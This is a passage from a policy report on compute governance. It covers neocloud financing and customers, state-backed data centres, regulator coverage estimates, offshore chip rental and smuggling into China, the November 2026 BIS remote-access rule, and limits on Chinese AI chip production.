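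Neoclouds have grown very quickly without reducing the hyperscalers' share of compute, at least through 2025. State-backed data centres are smaller but may be the bigger problem for monitoring, because some exist partly to keep foreign authorities out.

### How a neocloud works

A neocloud's business depends on long contracts. According to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, most of its customers commit to a fixed amount of capacity on "take-or-pay" terms, so they pay whether or not they use the chips. These contracts last about five years on average.

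CoreWeave then borrows against those contracts. It sets up a separate subsidiary for each large loan to buy the servers. *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated* explains that the subsidiary's assets secure the loan. The customer's payments go first to running costs and debt, and CoreWeave can spend only what is left. If the subsidiary defaults, the lenders can take the chips and the income from the contract.

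Lenders have become more comfortable with this arrangement. CoreWeave's first loan of this kind, from 2023, had an effective interest rate of 15%, while one from March 2026 had a fixed rate of about 5.9%.

CoreWeave had about 70 megawatts of power in use at the end of 2023 and more than 850 at the end of 2025. By June 2026 it had 1.5 gigawatts in use and contracts for about 3.7 gigawatts in all, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion*. Its backlog, the revenue customers have committed to for services not yet delivered, more than doubled from $60.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $132.5 billion nine months later.

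CoreWeave's debt has also grown, reaching about $46.9 billion at the end of September (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*). Its interest costs for the quarter were $846 million, four times its operating income. Customers now provide some of the money, and CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits from them over the following three months. Hyperscalers, by contrast, pay for data centres from the cash their businesses generate (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*).

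Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, is smaller but growing faster. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $981 million, nearly seven times as much as a year earlier, and it planned to invest about $27 billion during the year, according to Yicai's *Nebius第三季度营收9.81亿美元，同比增长571%* (2026). In late 2025 it expected to have 800 megawatts to 1 gigawatt of connected power by the end of 2026, according to Converge Digest (2025). It has since raised its target for contracted power to more than 4 gigawatts, but a contract for power can precede a working data centre by years.

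Less is public about the others. *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* (Christian, 2026) lists 18 major clouds that specialise in GPUs, and says the list is incomplete. CoreWeave had 41 cloud regions, all in the United States and Europe. Lambda had 16, including some in Japan, India and Israel, while Nebius had six and Crusoe five.

### The same few customers

Neoclouds rent most of their capacity to companies that a regulator would already be watching. Microsoft's share of CoreWeave's revenue rose further in 2025, to 67%. That share should fall as newer contracts begin, but those are with Meta, for up to $14.2 billion, and OpenAI, for up to $11.9 billion and then up to $6.5 billion more. Together they make up more than half of CoreWeave's backlog at the end of 2025. Nebius had more than $45 billion in long-term agreements by June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). Meta and Microsoft account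 for nearly all of that, Meta through a single contract that could be worth $27 billion and Microsoft through an earlier commitment of at least $17.4 billion.

Christian gives several reasons why Microsoft rents chips from a much smaller company. A hyperscaler needs two to four years to build a large data centre, while neoclouds have moved into buildings that already had plenty of power, such as former cryptocurrency mines. Renting also leaves the neocloud with the outdated chips if demand falls. And Nvidia has steered scarce chips towards neoclouds, partly so that Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't dominate the market.

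Small customers get much less computing capacity. Committed contracts produced 98% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and customers who rent by the hour produced the other 2%. In August 2026 its chief executive described near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). An unknown developer who wanted 40,000 connected chips for three months would therefore have had trouble renting them from CoreWeave, whatever checks the company ran.

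This protection is temporary. CoreWeave assumes its chips last six years, so many will outlive their first contract, and someone will then rent them for less. A default could release chips sooner, since lenders who seized them would want to sell them or rent them out quickly. The chips CoreWeave owned at the end of 2025 could support eight training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each lasting a month, and they will still be able to in 2030.

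SpaceX has become a large compute provider by renting out Colossus 1. Its AI business built the data centre to train its own models, then rented it to Anthropic. That one site equals more than a third of CoreWeave's fleet at the end of 2025. A list of cloud companies drawn up in 2025 would have left SpaceX out, so a reporting law would need to cover anyone who rents out enough compute, whatever their main business.

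### State-backed data centres

Governments mean different things by "sovereign compute". Some own the company that buys the chips, while others subsidise private clouds or invite American firms to build on their territory. Governments have announced plans for much more capacity than existed at the time.

| Project | Plan | Position at the end of 2025 | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, Abu Dhabi campus | 5 gigawatts, including 1 gigawatt for Stargate UAE | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 | OpenAI and Oracle for Stargate UAE, which the Emirati company G42 is building |
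| Saudi Arabia, Humain | About 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 | First large chip purchases approved | Humain, a company owned by the state's investment fund |
| European Union, AI gigafactories | Up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each | None built | Consortia of companies and public bodies |
| India, IndiaAI Mission | Subsidised access for startups and researchers | About 38,000 GPUs available | Private cloud companies |

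The EU already had public supercomputers, including JUPITER in Germany, which has about 24,000 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to H100s. But JUPITER serves many research projects at once. A finished gigafactory, by contrast, could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in a month or less.

The United States used chip sales to obtain some oversight in the Gulf. Its May 2025 agreement with the UAE reserved the Abu Dhabi campus's compute for American hyperscalers and other approved cloud providers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements. The announcement did not say what they would have to report, so it is unclear whether the department would learn anything about individual training runs.

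A GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100s by the usual measure, so each company could buy nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than 0.5% of the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and at about 2 kilowatts per GB300 it would use only 70 megawatts. But it is enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks, so a regulator looking for large training runs could not ignore these purchases.

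The export conditions are most useful while the buyer wants more chips. G42 has a strong reason to comply if its next gigawatt depends on American approval. It would have less reason once the campus was full, or if it could buy good enough chips elsewhere.

The US government can more easily oversee data centres run by Oracle and OpenAI, because American companies have to obey American law wherever they operate. India's scheme is harder for the US to oversee because Indian companies run the chips, but an Indian regulator could easily get their records. The Indian government already decides who receives the subsidy, so it has to know who the customers are.

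### How far the chokepoint has eroded

The hyperscalers' share rose through 2025 even as CoreWeave's power capacity more than doubled, so the ownership figures do not show erosion of the cloud chokepoint. Epoch AI left the first quarter of 2026 out of those figures because the data were not final, so any claim about 2026 must rely on indirect evidence.

CoreWeave's power capacity grew by about 76% in the first half of 2026. If the world's stock of AI compute was still tripling every year, it would have grown by 73% over the same six months. Newer chips do more work per watt, so CoreWeave's compute probably grew faster than its power capacity. On these numbers, CoreWeave at least kept its 4% share of the world's AI compute and may have gained a little.

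Investment plans may indicate a larger shift. Christian relays projections that hyperscalers would invest $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026, with about three quarters of it, or $450 billion to $525 billion, going to AI infrastructure. CoreWeave and Nebius together planned to spend $64 billion to $66 billion, which is 12 to 15% of the hyperscalers' AI infrastructure figure. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave owned only about 6% as much compute as the hyperscalers did, and Nebius would not have added much, since its revenue that autumn was roughly a tenth of CoreWeave's.

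Neoclouds were probably gaining ground in 2026, but comparing spending exaggerates the gain. Google and Amazon get more compute for their money by designing their own chips, and some of the neoclouds' spending pays for capacity that Microsoft and Meta will use.

Gartner (2026) forecasts that neoclouds will have 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, or about $53 billion a year. The forecast looks low, or Gartner defines the market narrowly, because CoreWeave's backlog alone, spread evenly over five years, would bring in about $26 billion a year. Either way, a share of cloud sales is weak evidence about the chips that Google and Meta use internally.

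### How many firms a regulator would have to cover

At the end of 2025 the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and xAI owned about 78% of the world's AI compute. A regulator who wanted to cover 90% would need another 12 percentage points from the 17% that belongs to neither these seven companies nor Chinese ones. The number of firms depends on how large the remaining owners are:

firms needed = 7 + 12 / average share of each further owner, in percentage points

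Nobody has published that average. Tesla's 120,000 H100-equivalents were about 0.6% of the world total, and probably few of the remaining owners were much larger. A regulator might also exclude Chinese-owned compute, which it probably couldn't reach, and aim for 90% of the rest. It would then need only 7.5 more percentage points.

| Average further owner | Firms for 90% of the world | Firms for 90% outside Chinese ownership |
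|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100-equivalents (1%) | 19 | 15 |
| 120,000 (0.6%) | 27 | 20 |
| 60,000 (0.3%) | 47 | 32 |

A reasonable guess is therefore 20 to 30 firms. That is several times more than the five hyperscalers, but an agency could manage it.

Covering 90% may be the wrong goal, however, because someone who wanted to avoid attention would look for chips in the other 10%. That 10% would be about 2 million H100-equivalents, enough in principle for 20 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, each lasting a month.

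It would make more sense to cover every firm that could host a training run large enough to worry the regulator. A three-month run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s. The unlisted 17% of compute came to 3.4 million H100-equivalents, so at most 106 further owners could each have had that many. The real number must be lower, since some owners have far more than 32,000 and many have far fewer. But if total compute triples in a year and the unlisted share stays the same, the maximum rises to about 320. The regulator would have to keep hiring, or raise its threshold and accept that it would miss older kinds of dangerous model.

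### Owner, operator and tenant

Counting owners also hides the fact that a chip's owner may not run it or know who is using it. Microsoft has rented capacity from CoreWeave to meet OpenAI's needs. CoreWeave leases most of its data centres from other companies, and told investors that "we do not control the operation of these third-party facilities". One training run could therefore involve a landlord, a subsidiary that owns the chips, CoreWeave, Microsoft and OpenAI.

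Each of these companies would have different information. The landlord knows how much electricity the building uses. The subsidiary has legal title to the chips, but it exists mainly to hold them as collateral for lenders. CoreWeave runs the servers and has software that monitors their performance during training and inference. Microsoft knows that the customer is OpenAI. CoreWeave might not know this if Microsoft resold the capacity under its own name. Only OpenAI knows what it is training and why.

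The company that runs the servers should be responsible for counting the computation, since it has the best measurements and can cut off access. The company that signs the contract with the final user should be responsible for checking that user's identity. A law that made the legal owner responsible would be simpler to write, but it would often put the duty on a subsidiary with no contact with the customer.

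Dividing the work between companies can lead an official to count the same computation twice or miss it entirely. Suppose OpenAI uses 20,000 H100s for 90 days through Microsoft, which rents them from CoreWeave. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 6 × 10^25 operations. If CoreWeave and Microsoft both report this and the official adds up the reports, the total is 1.2 × 10^26, and OpenAI appears to have crossed a threshold it never reached. If each company assumes the other will report, the official receives no report at all. Giving every large cluster an identification number, which both companies would include in their reports, should solve most of this problem.

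Resale can also help the regulator when the reseller is a hyperscaler. If Microsoft rents 20,000 chips from CoreWeave and 20,000 from Nebius for the same customer, neither neocloud can see the whole job, but Microsoft can. An obscure reseller would be more likely to hide the job's full size.

Young companies may also keep poor records. At the end of 2025 CoreWeave disclosed weaknesses in its financial controls, including too few qualified staff and ineffective controls over some computer systems used for accounting. This does not mean that its bills are wrong, but it matters because compute accounting relies on billing records. CoreWeave is the largest neocloud and faces the scrutiny of a stock market listing, so a regulator should not assume that smaller neoclouds keep better records.

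### Whether oversight needs a concentrated market

Some people will object that a regulator who finds it convenient to monitor five companies will come to prefer that there be only five. Having so few providers would hurt customers. Gartner says neoclouds often charge less than traditional clouds, and developers would lose bargaining power if the only large sellers were the hyperscalers, several of which build competing models. Relying on few providers is also risky. In October 2025 a fault in one of Amazon's American cloud regions disrupted banks, apps and government services in several countries.

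The objection is right about the costs, but monitoring can work with more firms. Banking regulators already apply know-your-customer duties to thousands of institutions. The United States alone has more than 4,000 insured banks, about 40 times the maximum number of further owners calculated above. A cloud regulator could exempt providers too small to host a large training run, which would spare most new companies the fixed costs of compliance. A developer could still split a run across several exempt providers, though slow connections between their sites would make training less efficient.

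Oversight still conflicts somewhat with competition. A provider just above the size threshold must pay for checks that slightly smaller rivals avoid and hyperscalers can easily afford. Large providers might therefore lobby for stricter rules than safety requires. A regulator could reduce large providers' advantage by running the identity checks itself, or by letting customers who pass them once use the result with any provider.

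National autonomy is harder to reconcile with monitoring. Gartner describes "sovereign neoclouds" that give customers contractual guarantees against foreign legal claims and access from abroad. A European hospital has good reasons to want these guarantees for its patients' records, but the same guarantees could keep an American regulator from learning about a training run in Europe. American officials can hardly insist that every other country's data centres report to Washington, particularly if those countries built them to depend less on the United States.

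A better arrangement could follow banking, where each country supervises its own banks against common standards and the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, publicly lists countries that fall short. Under a similar system for compute, Indian providers would report to an Indian regulator, which would share information about the largest training runs with regulators in other countries.

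Such a system would let countries have their own data centres while keeping them visible to others. But it would be slow to negotiate and would work only among governments that trusted each other with the information. A government that trained a frontier model in its own data centre would be reporting on itself, just as Google would, and no foreign regulator could fine it.

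## Offshore cloud rental and smuggled chips

A company that export law bars from buying American-designed chips can still get access to them in two ways. A data centre in Malaysia can buy Nvidia chips legally and rent them to a restricted Chinese company, or someone can smuggle the chips into China. The operator of a data centre that rents out chips knows its customer and keeps billing records, which a regulator with authority over it could request. When chips are smuggled, the people who know where they are have good reason to hide it.

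### Renting chips abroad

Renting was long legal because BIS, the US export control agency, did not treat computing as an export. It concluded in January 2009 that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to provide advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even one operating outside China. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that this requirement still applied, according to the legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026). A Chinese company's Singaporean subsidiary therefore could not buy 10,000 H100s without a licence, but it could rent them from a Singaporean firm.

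Nobody has published a total for Chinese rentals in South-East Asia, so the evidence consists of individual deals. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for around $100 million, for use by INF Tech, a Shanghai startup. In March 2026 the newspaper reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through a firm called Aolani Cloud. Those chips have roughly the computing power of 83,000 H100s and could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in five weeks.

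The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in South-East Asian data centres. The report cited two people with direct knowledge and gave no chip counts. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips, was an exception and trained in China.

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Investment figures like this don't show who uses the region's data centres, but much of the capacity presumably serves ordinary cloud customers, including American ones.

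Nvidia began limiting these rentals before the government did. It reportedly told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). This limit is weak because a large cloud company could still earn 49% of its revenue from Chinese customers and supply them with tens of thousands of chips.

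### How many chips smugglers have moved

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Their range is wide because they relied on press reports and other public evidence, which is patchy. If the median is right and the chips were all H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks.

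In July 2025, the Financial Times took a narrower approach, using sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade. It concluded that at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. This is a minimum because the newspaper could count only the deals it found. A server with eight B200s sold in China for about $489,000, so $1 billion spent entirely on these servers would have bought about 16,000 chips, or nearly 40,000 H100-equivalents.

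The highest estimate is from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which says, based on its own data, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports this figure without giving a method or time period. It implies 1.2 million H100-equivalents if the chips are H100s, at 1.25 kilowatts each, or 1.9 million if they are GB300s, at 2 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's count of Chinese companies' chips, which excludes smuggled ones, was about 1 million at the end of 2025. If SemiAnalysis is right, a regulator relying on official sales data would miss more than half of China's computing power.

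Nvidia's revenue by country is a poor guide to smuggling. Singapore accounted for 22% of its chip revenue in 2025 figures, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Such a gap can arise without smuggling, because companies often pay through a Singaporean office for chips that go straight to a data centre in another country, and most chips billed to Singapore never enter it. An American company's server order for Europe looks the same in these figures as a diverted shipment.

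Court cases give firmer evidence about individual shipments. They generally involve intermediaries and false statements about the final customer or destination.

| Made public | Defendants | Hardware involved, according to prosecutors |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025, Singapore | Three men charged with fraud | Servers worth about $390 million |
| August 2025, California | Two people linked to a small exporter, ALX Solutions | Tens of millions of dollars of chips, including H100s |
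| November 2025, Florida | Four people | 400 A100s, plus H100 and H200 orders that agents stopped |
| December 2025, Texas | Hao Global, its owner and two other men | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s |
| March 2026, New York | Three people tied to Supermicro | About $2.5 billion of servers |

Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty. Not all of the others in the table had been convicted when the cases became public, and the Supermicro co-founder denies the charges.

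Together the cases involve about $3 billion of hardware. Malaysian import records valued GB300s at about $45,000 each, so 1.5 gigawatts of them would cost around $34 billion. Either prosecutors have found less than a tenth of the smuggled chips or SemiAnalysis's figure is too high. The Supermicro case makes a large total more believable. It allegedly involved $2.5 billion of hardware, about 16 times as much as the Texas case, and a few undiscovered schemes of that size could add up to much more than the known cases.

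### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reported that the rule runs to 132 pages and that BIS used its powers under a 2018 law to skip the usual advance notice and comment. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (BIS, 2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reported that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, had never seen a BIS rule written outside the bureau.

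The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to an overseas data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea.

A data centre that bought chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later rents a large block of them to a Chinese company. Its owner or operator has to apply, even if it bought the chips second-hand. The rule covers indirect access too, so a data centre cannot avoid it by renting through a reseller. Morrison Foerster notes that the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply, so a server maker cannot avoid the rule by putting a few American chips in a mostly foreign product.

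The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). For each chip:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, or about 300 GB200s. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s running for a year would perform:

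760 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31,500,000 ≈ 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP

That is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. The Indonesian deal for INF Tech would have been nearly eight times the BIS limit, and ByteDance's plan in Malaysia about a hundred times the limit.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones. Data centres count as linked if they share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as one system. Without this rule, an operator could put 700 H100s in each of ten connected buildings and claim that none exceeded the limit. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might add their chips together, and to consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers.

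The licence duty depends on "knowledge", which in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoided finding out. Chip exporters, factories and data centres must also investigate who owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. This standard is weaker than strict liability, since a data centre that checked carefully and was deceived would have a defence, but one that accepted a shell company's address without checking further would not.

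These examples show how the duties would work, assuming in each case that the data centre has no other Chinese customers:

| Situation | Is a licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Nvidia ships chips to Norway, knowing that the data centre will rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Yes |
| The Norwegian data centre rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company | No |
| It later raises that to 1,000 | Yes |
| It rents 50,000 H100s to a Norwegian developer | No |
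| A Malaysian company buys H100s for Malaysian customers | Yes, because Malaysia is one of five listed countries |
| An American company buys H100s for its own use in Malaysia | No, but the seller has to report |

The five listed countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sellers using the exemption for American companies must report monthly, according to Stan. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chip exports.

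Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Under the rule, those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". That is a serious threat to a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but much less so to one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster describes several of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals as contestable, so some operators may challenge them.

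BIS will review licence applications case by case. It could in principle approve a rental on condition that the data centre reports how much computing power the customer uses, which would resemble the metering that Egan and Heim recommended instead of a ban. If BIS refuses nearly every application, the rule will have the same effect as the ban they opposed.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

The same rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published under the Biden administration in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The older rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Eighteen close allies would have faced few limits. Most other countries would have been capped at about 50,000 H100s each over three years, though operators that met American security and reporting standards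 could have obtained more. Countries under arms embargoes would have remained largely cut off.

The rule also controlled exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless developers had released them openly. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The November text made that official, but it kept a licence exception for chip manufacturing and continued to apply American controls worldwide to chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

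The Diffusion Rule would have been more useful to a regulator tracking compute, because it would have given officials a count of chips by country and regular reports from large foreign data centres, whoever their customers were. It would also have been much harder to run, and it angered friendly governments placed in the middle group. Countries that objected to a cap may prefer the new approach, although Malaysia and Singapore now need licences that Norway doesn't.

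### Who falls under the threshold

A limit of 760 H100s is very low for frontier training. A three-month run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s, or 42 times the limit, and the same run on 760 would take more than ten years. Any Chinese company that rents enough chips in one place to train a frontier model should therefore far exceed the limit, so small counting errors wouldn't matter.

The threshold also depends on the size of the rental, not on a running total, so a data centre can apply it when the customer signs the contract, before any training starts. Heim and colleagues had recommended recording the rate of computation for much the same reason.

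A customer could still rent smaller blocks from several unconnected companies. This would be easier for experiments and inference, which developers can divide among many sites, than for one large training run, which would require the sites to exchange data constantly. Connecting the sites might also make them "linked", but a data centre may not know that its customer has connected it to another company's machines, and without that knowledge it may have no duty to apply.

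The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which BIS considers less dangerous. But a data centre operator that can see only power use and network traffic may be unable to tell a large recommender from a language model. ByteDance runs both, so a provider would have to rely heavily on what ByteDance said its chips were doing, or ask for access to its code. This exemption is the clearest case in which the legal duty depends on the customer's work, and the one in which the provider has the least independent evidence.

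Otherwise, the duty depends on who owns the customer. The Norwegian developer in the table could train a model to find weaknesses in computer systems without anyone notifying BIS, while a Chinese hospital group would need a licence to train a harmless model for reading X-rays on 1,000 H100s. That makes sense for a rule meant to slow down China's military and its AI companies, but for general AI safety the rule is too broad and too narrow, because it covers harmless models and can miss dangerous ones.

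The rule also appears to leave out data centres in the United States, since the chips in them have not been exported. A regulator who wanted to know about every large training run would need separate legislation for American providers and for customers without Chinese owners.

Ownership checks could still be a useful start. A data centre that has already identified a customer's ultimate parent could easily record the number of chips rented and the length of the rental, which are the main things a compute regulator would want to know. The November rule does not require the data centre to report those details unless it needs a licence. But if Congress later created a general reporting duty, foreign data centres would already have staff and procedures for the hardest part, which is identifying the customer's ultimate parent.

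### How companies and governments have reacted

SemiAnalysis says cloud companies have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of AI business since the rule appeared. It also expects that Chinese developers may train at home and run their finished models overseas. If so, the rule could reduce what foreign regulators know about training, because a provider in Singapore would have records of a Chinese customer's inference but not of the training run that produced the model.

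Some data centre operators are waiting for changes. Serene Nah, who heads the Asia-Pacific business of the American company Digital Realty, pointed out that the rule was still interim (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). *Clearer US chip rules sought* (The Star, 2026) reported calls in Malaysia for clearer guidance on licensing. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington how the rule applies to data centres that serve third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). Nearly every cloud company serves third parties, so operators can't plan much until they get an answer.

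Malaysia has told operators to comply and has ordered those at its 117 approved data centre projects not to do business with Megaspeed or six related companies that the US has blacklisted. But The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that Johari told parliament officials did not know who was importing Nvidia's chips and had asked the United States for a list. He would use the list to build a public registry of shipments. His request is reasonable, since Nvidia and its partners have better records of chip sales than Malaysian customs does.

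The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim was willing to let Washington set conditions for American companies' chip production in Malaysia, but would not stop Chinese companies from investing there. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia could therefore keep operating with Malaysia's approval, even if it had trouble getting more American chips.

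Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, offered to help American officials carry out checks, although Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. Singapore will act against companies that break its own laws, which may explain why its prosecutors charged the three men with fraud in 2025. Thailand's vice minister for commerce said officials would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia was still reviewing the rule and consulting its industry.

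Before the November rule appeared, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argued that smuggling and grey markets were growing faster than governments' ability to contain them. It recommended adding other controls, including checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud. The rule adds some of these controls, but Chatham House also warned that one country acting alone leaves gaps at its borders. Malaysia's position on Chinese investment is an example.

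### Whether BIS can enforce the rule

BIS has a small budget for this job. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and increased that by roughly a quarter for 2026. That money has to cover controls on AI chips and everything else BIS regulates, from machine tools to aircraft parts.

The shortage of inspectors is the tightest limit on enforcement. Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025 that BIS had one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australia. The bureau may have added others since, but one officer visiting two sites a week would need more than a year to see each of Malaysia's 117 approved projects once, and someone could move the chips in that time. Megaspeed was inspected in June 2025, months after Commerce began investigating the company.

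An inspector can count chips and compare them with sales records. Checking a rental is harder, because a rack looks the same whether the customer is in Jakarta or Shanghai. The inspector would need contracts, payment records and login data, and might have to trace a customer's owners through several countries. BIS would probably learn more by requesting these records from all large data centres and visiting those with discrepancies than by touring buildings.

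Licensing will also take staff. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of export applications were stuck at BIS, a backlog one official called the longest in more than 30 years. Applications from five more countries, and from data centres with Chinese customers anywhere in the world, will add to the work. If reviews take too long, honest companies will lose business without any effect on smugglers, who never apply.

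Cooperation with other governments could make up for some of the shortage. Licence applications and the monthly reports on American companies' chips will give BIS much of the list that Malaysia wants. Sharing the names would disclose commercial information, and BIS may not trust every official who would see it. But with the list, Malaysian customs officers could check shipments entering and leaving their ports, which a lone American officer has no time to do.

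## Chips made outside the US-controlled supply chain

Some AI compute would be beyond the reach of American and allied regulators even if BIS stopped all smuggling and unlicensed rentals. Chinese companies design their own AI chips, make them in Chinese factories and install them in Chinese data centres.

Chinese companies owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make about 880,000 more in 2026, bringing the total to roughly 1.9 million. It expects Nvidia to ship 23 million in the same year. If Nvidia's chips still make up about three fifths of new compute, the world's stock will reach about 58 million, and the Chinese total will be around 3% of it.

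That is a small share, but 1.9 million H100-equivalents could in principle support 19 month-long training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. The true number is probably higher, because the estimate leaves out new chips from other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Baidu, and all chips already smuggled in. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American compute capacity at roughly seven times China's, which would imply a Chinese total of several million H100-equivalents.

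### What limits Chinese production

Export controls prevent SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, from buying ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC instead uses an older kind of lithography and exposes the finest layers several times, which is slower and causes more defects. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

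Memory is the tighter limit on Chinese AI chip production for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips this year, of which only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory that Chinese companies can make in quantity. The remaining 510,000, about a third, depend on stockpiled or smuggled HBM, so tighter enforcement against memory smuggling would reduce the number of chips that regulators cannot see.

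Epoch AI breaks down Nvidia's lead over what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

compute gap = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as its Chinese competition and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028, the memory gap should shrink to 11-fold as Chinese production grows, while the gap in compute per gigabyte should widen to ninefold. Nvidia would then produce about 100 times as much compute.

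| Year and assumption | Huawei's output in H100-equivalents | Month-long runs of 10^26 FLOP it could support at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2026, all sources of memory | 880,000 | 8 |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | 10 |
| 2028, with ten times as much smuggled HBM as Chinese HBM | About 11 million | 110 |
| 2030, very fast growth in Chinese HBM | 12 to 18 million | 120 to 180 |

Epoch AI calls the smuggling scenario implausible because the memory would cost more than $40 billion. The 2030 scenario is also deliberately optimistic. Even then, Huawei would make only 12 to 18% as much compute as Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. That small share may reassure an official concerned with America's lead, but a regulator looking for dangerous training runs should worry about the absolute amount. In the 2030 scenario, Huawei would make nearly as much compute in a year as the world had at the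 end of 2025.

### How good the chips are

Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. Nvidia's standard rack joins 72, while Huawei already sells a system of 384 and plans one of 8,192. In the larger system, data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested, so performance will depend on Huawei's software, which is much less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia.

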